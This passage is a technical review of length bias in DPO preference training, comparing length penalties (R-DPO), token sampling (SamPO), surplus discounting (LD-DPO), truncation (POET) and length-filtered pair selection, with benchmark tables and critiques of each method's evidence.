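The original DPO paper reported that the win rate stops improving within a few hundred steps of training on the dialogues. Park and colleagues suspected that length was the reason. They trained for two passes through the dialogue data with beta at 0.1, with and without the penalty, and tested the model during training.

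Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, while its answers almost doubled in length. After that, its answer length and KL divergence kept growing, but its win rate did not improve. The penalised model hardly lengthened its answers, and its win rate rose steadily throughout. At the end of the second pass, it had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with about half the answer length and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

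Park and colleagues think that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to rate higher, and then fails to learn subtler things about what people prefer. They think the length penalty lets training reach those subtler preferences. This is plausible, but the evidence is one run with the penalty and one without. The text gives alpha as 0.1 for the penalised run, ten times the highest value in the main dialogue experiments, which may be a typo for 0.01. Comparing the two runs at the end of the second pass also favours the penalised one, because anyone monitoring the win rate would have stopped the ordinary run at its peak.

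A follow-up a few months later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. It studied over-optimisation, in which the win rate first rises and then falls as a model moves away from its reference model. Park was one of the lead authors, and the team tried the length penalty on the Reddit summaries, again with Pythia 2.8B. The penalty gave higher length-corrected win rates, but it did not prevent the fall and "might even exacerbate it". Where the KL constraint was weak, the penalised models did worse than ordinary DPO. The steady improvement in the dialogue run may therefore not be typical.

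### Length in the training pairs and in the model's own answers

To find out why DPO models are so wordy, Park and colleagues took models with beta at 0.1, computed the implicit reward of many answers, and fitted a straight line to predict reward from length. Length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variation in reward ($R^2$) on the models' own answers, but little or none on the training answers. With a strong penalty, reward on the training answers fell as length increased, but the penalised models' rewards still rose with length on the answers they wrote themselves.

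Park and colleagues conclude that the length bias appears when the model extrapolates beyond the answers in its training data. They compare this to a known problem in RLHF, where a reward model gives high scores to answers unlike any it was trained on.

However, some of the link would appear even in a model with no preference for length. When the trained model writes an answer, it samples tokens that are on average more likely under itself than under the reference model. The average log-ratio of these tokens is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The answer's log-ratio is the sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. If the average is 0.05 per token, an answer of 100 tokens comes to about 5 and one of 200 tokens to about 10. The training answers were not sampled from the trained model, so their log-ratios can be negative and need not grow with length. An $R^2$ of 30 to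 46% is therefore weaker evidence of a learned preference for length than it seems.

Arithmetic is probably only part of the explanation. In the follow-up, Rafailov and colleagues repeated the regression with Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. Length accounted for more of the reward in the weaker models and in models with a smaller KL budget. Arithmetic alone would predict the opposite for the KL budget, because a model that stays close to its reference model has tiny average log-ratios, which random variation should obscure. The researchers hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features such as length.

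The length penalty covers only the answers in the training pairs, so the model can still come to favour answers outside them, as a small example in the follow-up shows. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, in which one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. If the reference model gives the three equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. The loss is therefore the same when A and B each have a probability of one half as when both have almost none and C, which never appeared in the data, has nearly all of it.

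The length penalty does not directly limit the length of answers outside the training pair. If A and B are the pair and A is longer, the penalty makes A less likely relative to B. The length of a third answer, C, does not appear in the loss, so C could be 1,000 tokens long without being penalised. In practice, though, what a model learns about some answers affects how it treats similar ones. Park and colleagues' penalised models did write much shorter answers, so the penalty's effect clearly carries over to a large extent.

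### Three rounds of iterative DPO

Liu and colleagues applied the penalty to pairs sampled from the model itself, starting from OpenChat 3.5, a 7B model built on Mistral. In each round, a separate 34B reward model picks the better of two answers to every prompt, and DPO trains the model on these pairs for one pass. The first round uses highly ranked, ready-made answers from Nectar, the dataset that supplied the prompts. In later rounds, the latest model writes both answers and also serves as the reference model. The penalty, with alpha at 0.02, starts in the second round.

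Replacing the reference model each time makes length harder to control. Beta limits how far the model can move in one round, but nothing ties the third round to the original model, so a moderate increase in length can compound. The results on AlpacaEval 2 show how far this went without a penalty:

| Model | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 |
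| Round 1, before the penalty starts | 29.4 | 30.5 | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1 | 41.7 | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 |
| Round 3, without penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 |

Without the penalty, the final model's raw win rate was 7 points higher and its length-controlled (LC) win rate was 5 points lower. One sentence in the paper gives the unpenalised model's LC win rate as 12%, but this is probably a mistake for the 12-point gap between its two win rates. The penalised model's two win rates are nearly the same because its answers were about as long as those of its opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, so the length correction changed little. The unpenalised model's LC win rate may be too high, since the correction is less reliable when a model's answers are much longer than its opponent's on nearly every prompt.

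This is the best evidence that the penalty works. Both versions used the same loop and the same beta, but their answers were very different in length. Over the three rounds of the penalised version, the reward model's average score for the sampled answers rose from −6.57 to −4.31 while their length hardly changed, so longer answers don't explain the improvement. However, Liu and colleagues tried only one alpha, and they tuned beta for the unpenalised version.

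The penalised model got worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The starting model scored 72.0%, and the penalised version scored 73.7% after the first round, 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Almost all of the fall came in the second round, which was the first to use the penalty and also the first to train on the model's own answers. Either change, or both, could have caused the fall. Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K scores for the version without a penalty, so the reported results cannot separate the two effects.

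On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, the model won 22.1% of comparisons after one round of ordinary DPO, 20.7% after three rounds with the penalty, and 18.1% after three rounds without it. If the extra rounds did harm, the penalty seems to have reduced that harm rather than caused it. Gaps of one or two points on 500 prompts could also be due to chance. The penalised version also scored higher on MT-Bench, with 7.02 against 6.41 for the unpenalised one.

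A second test of the penalty in iterative DPO found much less benefit. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Mistral 7B for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. With alpha at 0.01, the penalty shortened the average answer by about 6%, from 1,709 characters to 1,613. The LC win rate went from 13.13% to 13.07%, which is effectively no change, since repeated runs of other methods in the paper differed by more than a point. MT-Bench rose from 6.53 to 6.80.

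Those answers were shorter than Liu and colleagues' to begin with, so the penalty had less to prevent. Still, 6% is surprisingly little. Kim and colleagues set beta to only 0.01 in their iterative DPO runs, and at so low a beta the same alpha should penalise length severely. Their trial runs after one round are stranger still:

| Penalty (alpha) | LC win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
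| None | 10.48 | 1,418 |
| 0.01 | 11.09 | 1,385 |
| 0.1 | 9.99 | 1,519 |

The strongest penalty gave the longest answers, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that simple length control is unstable. However, their printed loss has the length term outside the sigmoid. If they trained with this loss, the term would be a constant with no effect on training, and the three runs would differ only by chance. The formula also lacks a logarithm, so it may just be a misprint, in which case the long answers at an alpha of 0.1 remain unexplained. Either way, the result is weak evidence against a correctly implemented penalty.

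Another 2025 study, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, also used a mild penalty. It included R-DPO as a baseline for its own method, and tuning R-DPO on validation data gave an alpha of 0.003 with beta at 0.1. At that setting, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.5.

### Mathematics, code and larger models

The most serious evidence against the penalty comes from *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's report on the Ling models it built for release. These are mixture-of-experts models, the larger of which has 290 billion parameters in total. The team reports that it tried length-regularised DPO early in development. The penalty shortened the answers but did not improve overall performance, and ordinary DPO did better, especially in mathematics and coding.

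The team hypothesises that hard problems in these fields often need long solutions, and that the penalty weakens the training signal from them. This fits how R-DPO weights pairs. If the correct solution is 300 tokens longer than the wrong one and alpha is 0.01, the pair's starting weight is about 0.05, a tenth of what ordinary DPO would give it. The model then learns very little from an example that may show the steps it was missing.

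There is also less reason to penalise length in pairs where a solution wins because its final answer is correct. The penalty makes sense as a correction for judges who favour long answers, but that bias has less effect on these pairs. The penalty can then favour short solutions whether or not they are right.

The Ling team gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't name the alpha or the model it used. An alpha that was too high could have produced the same result. Liu and colleagues report maths scores, but without a control. The two reports are a good reason to test mathematics and code separately before adopting the penalty, but they don't show how large the damage is or whether a smaller alpha would avoid it. The Ling team suggests that future methods adapt the penalty to the task.

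Training without a length correction can also hurt a model. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), ordinary DPO raised a 32B reasoning model's average output from 6,273 to 7,839 tokens, and the model did substantially worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. LD-DPO, a different correction that gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that exceeds the shorter one's length, avoided this and improved reasoning overall. Correcting for length therefore doesn't have to hurt reasoning, though R-DPO's method might.

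A remedy of this kind had almost no effect in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on the development of T-pro-2.1, a Russian-language model for corporate use. In trials with the 8B version of Qwen3, DPO lengthened the average answer on a Russian version of Arena-Hard from 1,388 tokens to 2,064. The team then rebalanced training to favour shorter chosen answers, citing Park and colleagues. The average fell only to 2,010 tokens, and the win rate was 85.6% compared with 85.1%. R-DPO also favours pairs with short winners, but it does so through the loss. The team describes rebalancing the training set, so it may have changed the data instead.

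The T-pro team gave up DPO for this stage and switched to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to a prompt and learns from their scores. With the reward model's score alone, the length problem got worse, and the model began adding extra questions and answering them. The team then reduced the reward according to how long an answer was compared with a much larger model's answer to the same prompt. Unlike R-DPO on a fixed dataset, this penalty applies to what the model is currently writing and allows long answers where the larger model's answer is also long. With this penalty, the average answer had 1,274 tokens, but the win rate was only 82.7%. A stronger KL penalty raised the win rate to 86.0%, slightly above DPO, with answers of 1,220 tokens.

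## Scoring both answers on the same number of tokens

SamPO, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes the implicit rewards of both answers from the same number of tokens, so the longer answer no longer has more terms to add up. R-DPO instead keeps DPO's scores and adds a separate correction for length, with an extra setting to tune that SamPO doesn't need.

### What a sum over tokens does to a pair

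Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of every token in both the chosen and the rejected answer to 0.1, so the per-token average favours neither. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 150, the log-ratios sum to 30 and 15. With beta at 0.1, the reward gap $\Delta$ is 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of preferring the chosen answer under the Bradley-Terry model. If the lengths are swapped, the gap is −1.5. Lu and colleagues call the reward overestimated in the first case and underestimated in the second.

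These labels assume the log-ratios are positive. But DPO can also lower the chosen answer's probability, as long as it lowers the rejected answer's more. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a known issue in their paper *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. If every log-ratio in the example were −0.1, the 300-token winner would have a gap of −1.5, and its reward would be too low instead of too high. Summing over tokens magnifies the average log-ratio, whether positive or negative, so it doesn't always favour the longer answer.

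Lu and colleagues also argue that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to training, but this is only half right, because length affects the gradient's two factors in opposite ways. The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.82 at a gap of −1.5 to 0.18 at a gap of 1.5, so by weight alone the pair with the long winner counts for less. The other factor is the update to the two answers, which has one term per token. At the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, the pair with the 300-token winner contributes 300 terms that make chosen tokens more likely and 150 that make rejected tokens less likely. With the lengths reversed, the counts are 150 and 300. Their argument holds for this second factor, and it fits the rapid early lengthening that Park and colleagues saw.

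Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* that the effects of long winners and long losers don't cancel out. Raising the probability of a long winner teaches the model to write long answers, but lowering the probability of a long loser doesn't by itself make the short winner more likely, because the lost probability can go to any other answer.

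### The SamPO algorithm

For each training pair, SamPO works as follows:

1. Run both complete answers through the trained model and the reference model, and compute each token's log-ratio.
2. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the shorter answer.
3. Draw $T$ token positions at random from each answer, without repeats.
4. Add up the log-ratios at those positions and put the two sums into the ordinary DPO loss.

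If $\rho_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, and $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the positions drawn from the chosen and the rejected answer, the reward gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \rho_t - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \rho_t, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = T = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|).$$

SamPO uses every token of the shorter answer and samples the same number from the longer one. The longer answer's text stays whole, so each token's probability still depends on everything before it. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), who wrote their own implementation, add that the trained model and the reference model must use the same positions, and that the positions change at every step. A token that SamPO doesn't draw has no effect on that step's update. But if training makes three passes through the data and one answer is twice as long as the other, each token of the longer answer has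 an 87.5% chance of being drawn at least once.

Suppose the chosen answer has six tokens with a log-ratio of 0.2 each, and the rejected answer has three tokens with a log-ratio of 0.3 each. Before scaling by beta, DPO computes $1.2 - 0.9 = +0.3$ and treats the pair as correctly ranked. SamPO uses only three of the six chosen tokens and computes $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$. It treats the pair as wrongly ranked because, per token, the model has moved further towards the rejected answer.

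With so few tokens, the difference is small. At a beta of 0.1, the pair's weight is 0.49 under DPO and 0.51 under SamPO. With 300 and 150 tokens and the same log-ratios per token, the gap after scaling by beta is +1.5 under DPO and −1.5 under SamPO, which gives weights of 0.18 and 0.82.

### Length normalisation with noise

Each token of an answer has a chance of $T/|y|$ of being drawn, so the expected sum is

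$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in S} \rho_t\Big] = \frac{T}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \rho_t = T\,\bar\rho,$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the answer's mean log-ratio. The expected reward gap is therefore $\beta\,T\,(\bar\rho_w - \bar\rho_l)$. On average, SamPO compares the mean log-ratios of the two answers and multiplies the difference by the length of the shorter one.

The factor $T$ distinguishes SamPO from plain averaging. SamPO removes the effect of a length difference within a pair but keeps the effect of overall length. Two answers of 500 tokens still get ten times the reward gap of two answers of 50 tokens with the same mean log-ratios. Plain averaging removes both effects. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on the Violetto model, uses the mean log-ratio with beta at 5. That is much less extreme than it sounds, because the mean is far smaller than the sum. For a pair whose shorter answer has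 50 tokens, it gives the same expected gap as SamPO with beta at 0.1.

The noise comes from the longer answer. In the example, all six chosen tokens had the same log-ratio, so the draw made no difference. Suppose instead that three of them have a log-ratio of 0.4 and the other three have zero. The mean is still 0.2, but there are now 20 possible draws, and their sums range from 0 to 1.2. In 19 of the 20 the gap is negative, and in one it is +0.3. In general the variance of the sum is

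$$T\,v\,\Big(1 - \frac{T}{|y|}\Big),$$

where $v$ is the sample variance of the answer's token log-ratios. With 150 tokens drawn from 300 and a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, the sum has a standard deviation of about 4.3, or 0.43 after multiplying by a beta of 0.1. That is noticeable for a single pair but should largely average out over thousands.

A more basic objection to normalising at all is that DPO's derivation requires the sum over tokens, because the reward depends on the log-ratio of the whole answer. A model that fitted the DPO loss perfectly would have the right reward gap for every pair, whatever the lengths, but one that fitted the SamPO loss perfectly would not in general maximise reward minus the KL penalty. The case for SamPO therefore depends on what happens in real training, which stops long before a perfect fit.

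*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) makes a similar objection. Its method gives some tokens more weight than others. When the team added length normalisation, scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell significantly. They argue that normalising makes the model maximise the average reward per token, even when this lowers the total. They had to raise beta to 2.0 for this test, so a poor choice of beta could explain some of the drop.

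### Training only on pairs with shorter winners

To show that the sum causes problems by itself, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, selected only by length. In one, every chosen answer was longer than the rejected one, and in the other, every chosen answer was shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B, an open chat model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, on each subset and on the full data. They tested each resulting model on five benchmarks: GSM8K, IFEval, PiQA (everyday physics), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (recognising true statements).

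| Training pairs | Average, DPO | Average, SamPO | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| All | 52.0 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

Before preference training, the model averaged 49.7 and scored 37.2 on IFEval, so DPO on short winners did severe damage, and SamPO prevented most of it. The damage was worst on tests that require a written answer. GSM8K fell from 40.6 to 34.5 and IFEval fell almost to zero, while MMLU, a multiple-choice test, lost less than a point. The model seems to have lost the ability to write properly more than it lost knowledge. This may be because, when every loser is longer than its winner, DPO's early updates contain more terms that lower token probabilities than terms that raise them.

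The result is strong evidence that DPO handles short winners badly, but it is weaker evidence for SamPO than the nine-point difference suggests. The SamPO-trained model only matched the untrained model's average, and its IFEval score was still three points lower, so training on 27,000 preference pairs produced no measurable improvement on these benchmarks.

The results for pairs with longer winners don't support the other half of the diagnosis. Training on this subset gave a lower average than training on the full data (51.0 against 52.0), which Lu and colleagues attribute to overestimated rewards. If that were the cause, SamPO should have recovered the loss, but its average was slightly lower still. The subset is less than half the size of the full dataset, which could explain the drop just as well.

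### Averaging, top tokens, seeds and beta

If SamPO is length normalisation with noise, averaging should do about as well. Lu and colleagues tested a version that multiplies each answer's mean log-ratio by the average length of the two answers. Tulu2-13B trained this way on the full UltraFeedback data had an LC win rate of 14.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.6% for SamPO and 15.0% for ordinary DPO. Its answers were also shorter than SamPO's, at 283 tokens against 339. The two models' benchmark averages were close, at 52.4 and 53.0.

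The SamPO paper concludes that averaging loses useful variation between tokens. But the two versions differ in scale. For a pair with 300 and 150 tokens, averaging multiplies the difference in means by the average length, 225, while SamPO multiplies it by the shorter length, 150, so averaging exaggerates the gap most in the pairs with the most unequal lengths. It isn't clear that random sampling helps without a test of an averaged version scaled by the shorter length, which would have separated the effect of sampling from the effect of scale.

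Another variant scores the $T$ tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of drawing $T$ at random. It did no better than DPO, with an LC win rate of 14.3%. This is expected, because choosing the largest values brings the length advantage back. All of the shorter answer's tokens are counted, while the longer answer's lowest log-ratios are left out. In the example with three chosen tokens at 0.4 and three at zero, this rule gives the chosen answer a sum of 1.2, the same as under DPO.

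The results are stable despite the random draw. With three random seeds on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the LC win rate was 35.1%, 34.4% and 34.0%, and the average length stayed between 372 and 378 tokens. These runs used iterative SamPO, which updates the reference model during training, so they don't directly measure how much ordinary SamPO runs vary. If the variation is similar, the three-point lead over averaging is larger than chance would usually produce.

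The beta sweep is more surprising. These models had one pass through the data instead of three:

| Beta | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 421 |
| 0.5 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 424 |
| 0.3 | 28.5 | 28.2 | 422 |
| 0.1 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 420 |
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 396 |
| 0.01 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 317 |

With SamPO, lowering beta let this model move further from its reference model and made its answers shorter, whereas in Park and colleagues' experiments with ordinary DPO it made answers longer. The starting model also contributes to this difference, since ordinary DPO hardly changed this model's answer length. The LC win rate kept rising as beta fell, but the raw win rate peaked at a beta of 0.3 and was three points lower at 0.01, as usually happens when a judge biased towards long answers scores shorter ones. The average over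 the five benchmarks stayed between 61.2 and 61.9 at every beta, so the choice of beta mostly affects how the model writes.

### Human ratings of a 72B model

Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO on a much larger model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen1.5-72B, with one training pass through about 480,000 preference samples. They evaluated it on three kinds of task, each with 500 to 1,000 difficult examples. Thirty annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree, marked answers as acceptable or incorrect, and several checked each example.

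| Acceptable answers (%) | Starting model | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81.3 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 69.5 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| Role-play | 59.1 | 57.4 | 63.6 |
| Average | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.2 |

This is some of the best evidence for SamPO, because the annotators judged each answer by itself. Length can sway people who are choosing between two answers, but it matters less when they only have to decide whether one answer is acceptable. With 500 examples per task, chance could easily explain the two-point lead over DPO in reading comprehension, but not the ten-point lead in logical reasoning. It is surprising that the largest gain was in logical reasoning, because the Ling team found that R-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in mathematics and coding. SamPO may have done better partly because it reduces the influence of a long correct solution less drastically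 than a strong length penalty does. The paper gives no answer lengths for this model, so it is unclear whether SamPO shortened the answers as well as improving them.

### Discounting the surplus: LD-DPO

SamPO treats all tokens of the longer answer alike. Length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO), from Liu, Bai and colleagues, distinguishes between them by position. It splits the longer answer at the length $T$ of the shorter one, counts the first $T$ tokens in full, and discounts the surplus. In place of the trained model's log-probability for an answer, it uses

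$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t=T+1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Alpha here is a discount factor between 0 and 1, whereas in R-DPO it is the penalty per token. At 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and at 0 the longer answer's surplus tokens have no influence on the update. The shorter answer has no surplus, so the discount never applies to it.

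The theoretical argument for the method is less convincing than the method. Liu, Bai and colleagues differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers, and find that the ratio of the derivatives (chosen to rejected, ignoring sign) is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}.$$

The usual DPO gradient gives both answers the same weight, even when one is much longer. The loss has a far larger derivative with respect to the long answer's probability, because that probability is a product of many token probabilities and is therefore tiny. But training adjusts the model's parameters, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and the tiny probability cancels. The imbalance comes from the number of terms, as in SamPO's diagnosis, and LD-DPO does reduce it.

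The discount needs tuning for each model. The best values of alpha were 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and 0.1 to 0.2 lower for models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, answers got much shorter as alpha fell from 1 to 0.5. Below 0.5, their length changed little and their quality declined. Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the surplus contains real information about what people prefer, so training shouldn't discard it completely. They also suggest that more capable models need less of a discount, but this is only a guess, because they tested three model families that differ in many other ways.

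They then applied the discount to only one side of the pair. On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO gave answers averaging 393 tokens. Discounting only chosen answers reduced this to 352, discounting only rejected answers to 351, and discounting both to 308. The two separate reductions therefore add up to nearly the combined one, and about half the shortening comes from pairs in which the rejected answer is longer. This seems odd at first, because discounting a long rejected answer weakens the training signal against long answers.

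The way the loss treats the reference model may explain it. As *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* prints it, the LD-DPO loss discounts the surplus for the trained model but not for the reference model, so the longer answer has a positive score before training begins. If it has 50 surplus tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and alpha is 0.5 and beta is 0.1, its starting score is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 25 = 1.25$. The pair's weight then falls from 0.5 to 0.22 if the longer answer is the chosen one, and rises to 0.78 if it is the rejected one. In this form, LD-DPO contains a hidden length penalty that works like R-DPO's, at 0.025 per token in this example. Discounting long rejected answers would then shorten the model's answers by giving more influence to pairs where the chosen answer is shorter. Discounting the reference model too removes the hidden penalty,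 so anyone who implements LD-DPO should decide deliberately whether to do so.

LD-DPO doesn't always stop answers from growing. With alpha at 0.3, the 32B reasoning model in *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* still averaged 7,445 tokens, and its answers grew only about a quarter less than with ordinary DPO. LD-DPO's average score over five benchmarks was four points higher than DPO's, but about three quarters of that advantage came from IFEval.

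### What each method discards

Xiao and colleagues take the idea to its limit. Their method, POET, cuts both answers to the length of the shorter one before training and then applies the DPO loss as usual. This is LD-DPO with alpha at 0, if the reference model's surplus goes too. For a pair with answers of 300 and 150 tokens, the methods treat the longer answer as follows:

| Method | Tokens of the longer answer that count | Total weight, in tokens |
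|---|---|---|
| DPO | All 300 in full | 300 |
| SamPO | A new random 150 at each step | 150 |
| LD-DPO, alpha 0.5 | The first 150 in full, the rest at half weight | 225 |
| POET | The first 150 only | 150 |

SamPO discards half the answer at each step but no part of it permanently, whereas POET never trains on the end of the longer answer. Which is better depends on where the difference in quality lies. In the six-token answer from before, three tokens have a value of 0.4 and three have a value of zero. POET gives this answer a score of 1.2 if the high values come first and zero if they come last. SamPO gives it 0.6 on average in either case. A single draw can include all three high-value tokens or none of them, but over many steps they count for about half their full value.

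In chat data, the important tokens seem to come early. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO model with its reference model at each position in an answer and found that the two differed most in the first tokens and progressively less after that. Xiao and colleagues tested how often cutting the longer answer changes which answer is better. They had a model complete the cut answer, then used a reward model to compare the completed answer with the shorter answer. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data.

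The POET paper also proves that comparing equally long openings leads to the same optimal model as comparing whole answers, if each opening is credited with the reward still to come. But nobody knows that future reward in practice, so POET leaves it out. This does little harm if the rest of the answer would be about equally good after either opening, which the paper found to be roughly true when the openings were long enough.

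Cutting both answers to the same length helps much more than just shortening them. On a Mistral 7B model, ordinary DPO had an LC win rate of 12.9%. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first half of each answer, so that the longer one was still longer, the rate rose to 17.2%. It was 24.7% when they cut both answers to the same length, and 23.5% when they kept only the first quarter of those equal-length answers. SamPO reached 22.4% in the same set-up, which is independent support for the method. The results also suggest that most of the benefit comes from equal token counts, and that which tokens are used matters less.

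POET does not always help. It lowered the LC win rate by 2.8 points in a test where the better answer stayed better after truncation in 93.8% of pairs, but it helped in two tests where this rate was 98.5% and 98.9%. Xiao and colleagues warn against using it where the end of the answer decides its quality, as in a mathematics problem with a final result. SamPO would be safer there, since it samples the end as often as any other part.

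The token that marks the end of an answer keeps all of these methods from being completely neutral about length. The shorter answer always keeps its end marker, while POET removes the longer answer's marker and SamPO includes it only some of the time. If the shorter answer won, training therefore teaches the model to stop there more than it teaches it not to stop later. If the shorter answer lost, training discourages stopping early. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that this single token matters in their own method, which reverses the preference in many pairs. In early runs, these reversals lowered the end marker's probability so often that the model could no longer stop and repeated the same sentence up to the length limit. They fixed this by leaving the marker out of the score.

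### When SamPO's answers shrank to two words

Yamamoto and Kawahara also ran SamPO as a baseline, and the resulting model's answers averaged only two words. They were teaching Llama-3-8B-Instruct the contents of 265 articles, mostly by training it on synthetic text about them. A round of preference training was then meant to help the model recall what it had learned. They tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles, with a prompt that asked for reasoning before the final choice. After SamPO, the model wrote only "Answer: X.", with a letter in place of the X.

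Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest this happens because SamPO no longer pushes down the long rejected answers in proportion to their length, which leaves only the pull towards the chosen answers. In their account, giving reasons then brings no benefit, so the model settles on the shortest reply that fits the required format. They say that "the causal link is untested".

This explanation is probably incomplete. The chosen answers for the multiple-choice questions averaged 61 words and contained reasoning, so training the model towards them should produce answers longer than two words. KTO, which scores answers one at a time and doesn't sample tokens, also led to two-word answers. The end marker could have contributed, though nobody has tested this explanation either. The chosen answers were nearly always shorter than the rejected ones, so SamPO reinforced their end markers at every step but pushed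 down the rejected answers' end markers less than half the time.

The conditions were unusual. The chosen answers came from a fixed template and the rejected ones from the model itself, and the rejected answer was longer in 98.1% of the multiple-choice pairs and 99.5% of the free-text pairs. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so in most pairs the main difference to learn was style. The model was also already terse, with a median answer of 11 words before preference training and five after ordinary DPO. The data already favoured shorter answers, and SamPO shortened them further than DPO did.

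The short answers did not reduce accuracy. SamPO scored 57.3%, compared with 56.2% before preference training and 54.6% at the end of ordinary DPO. The gain over the starting model is small enough to be chance, since three runs of the new method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points. But SamPO's accuracy held steady to the end of training, while DPO's fell more than a point from its peak. The new method scored highest, at 59.2%, with answers of about 200 words that referred back to the story before giving a choice. SamPO's two-word answers are enough for a multiple-choice test, but they leave out reasoning that a user might want.

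SamPO can also fail by making answers longer than ordinary DPO does. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that, with the MultiPref preference data, SamPO increased answer length 38% more than DPO did for a 0.5B model and 7% more for an 8B model, though the 7% difference is within the margin of error. Even in Lu and colleagues' experiments, SamPO's summaries of Reddit posts were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

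These results conflict less than they appear to, because equal token counts stop the sum from inflating a longer answer's score but don't hide which answer is longer. The tokens that SamPO draws from a long winner may come from a sentence that promises five sections, or from the heading of the fourth, and training makes those tokens more likely. If the winners in a dataset are consistently longer or shorter than the losers, the model can still learn that difference from equal samples. Preventing this requires changing the pairs.

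## Selecting training pairs by length

Teams that build their own preference data usually sample several answers to each prompt, have a judge score them, and pair the best answer with the worst. Because judges tend to score long answers higher, the chosen answer is often the longer one, and the model can learn that difference whatever loss the team uses. To avoid this, the team can drop pairs whose answers differ too much in length, penalise length when ranking answers, or use the shortest correct answer as the chosen one.

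Suppose a user asks a chatbot a factual question, a model writes four answers, and a judge scores them out of 10:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Score | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 9 | Right |
| B | 300 | 8 | Right |
| C | 190 | 7 | Right |
| D | 250 | 4 | Wrong |

The usual rule pairs response A with response D. A is better, but it is also 230 tokens longer, so training on the pair teaches the model to write longer responses as well as to get the facts right.

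### Dropping unequal pairs

The simplest remedy is to discard such pairs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3* for the Instruct versions of the Allen Institute for AI's open models, which answer without writing out their reasoning first. Their pairs came from two sources, and in both the chosen answer tended to be longer. In the first, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the chosen answer, a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, and no judge compared them. Larger models write longer answers, so the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of these pairs. In the second, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models, and the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs.

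Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens. They applied the limit only to ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, because they had found that longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

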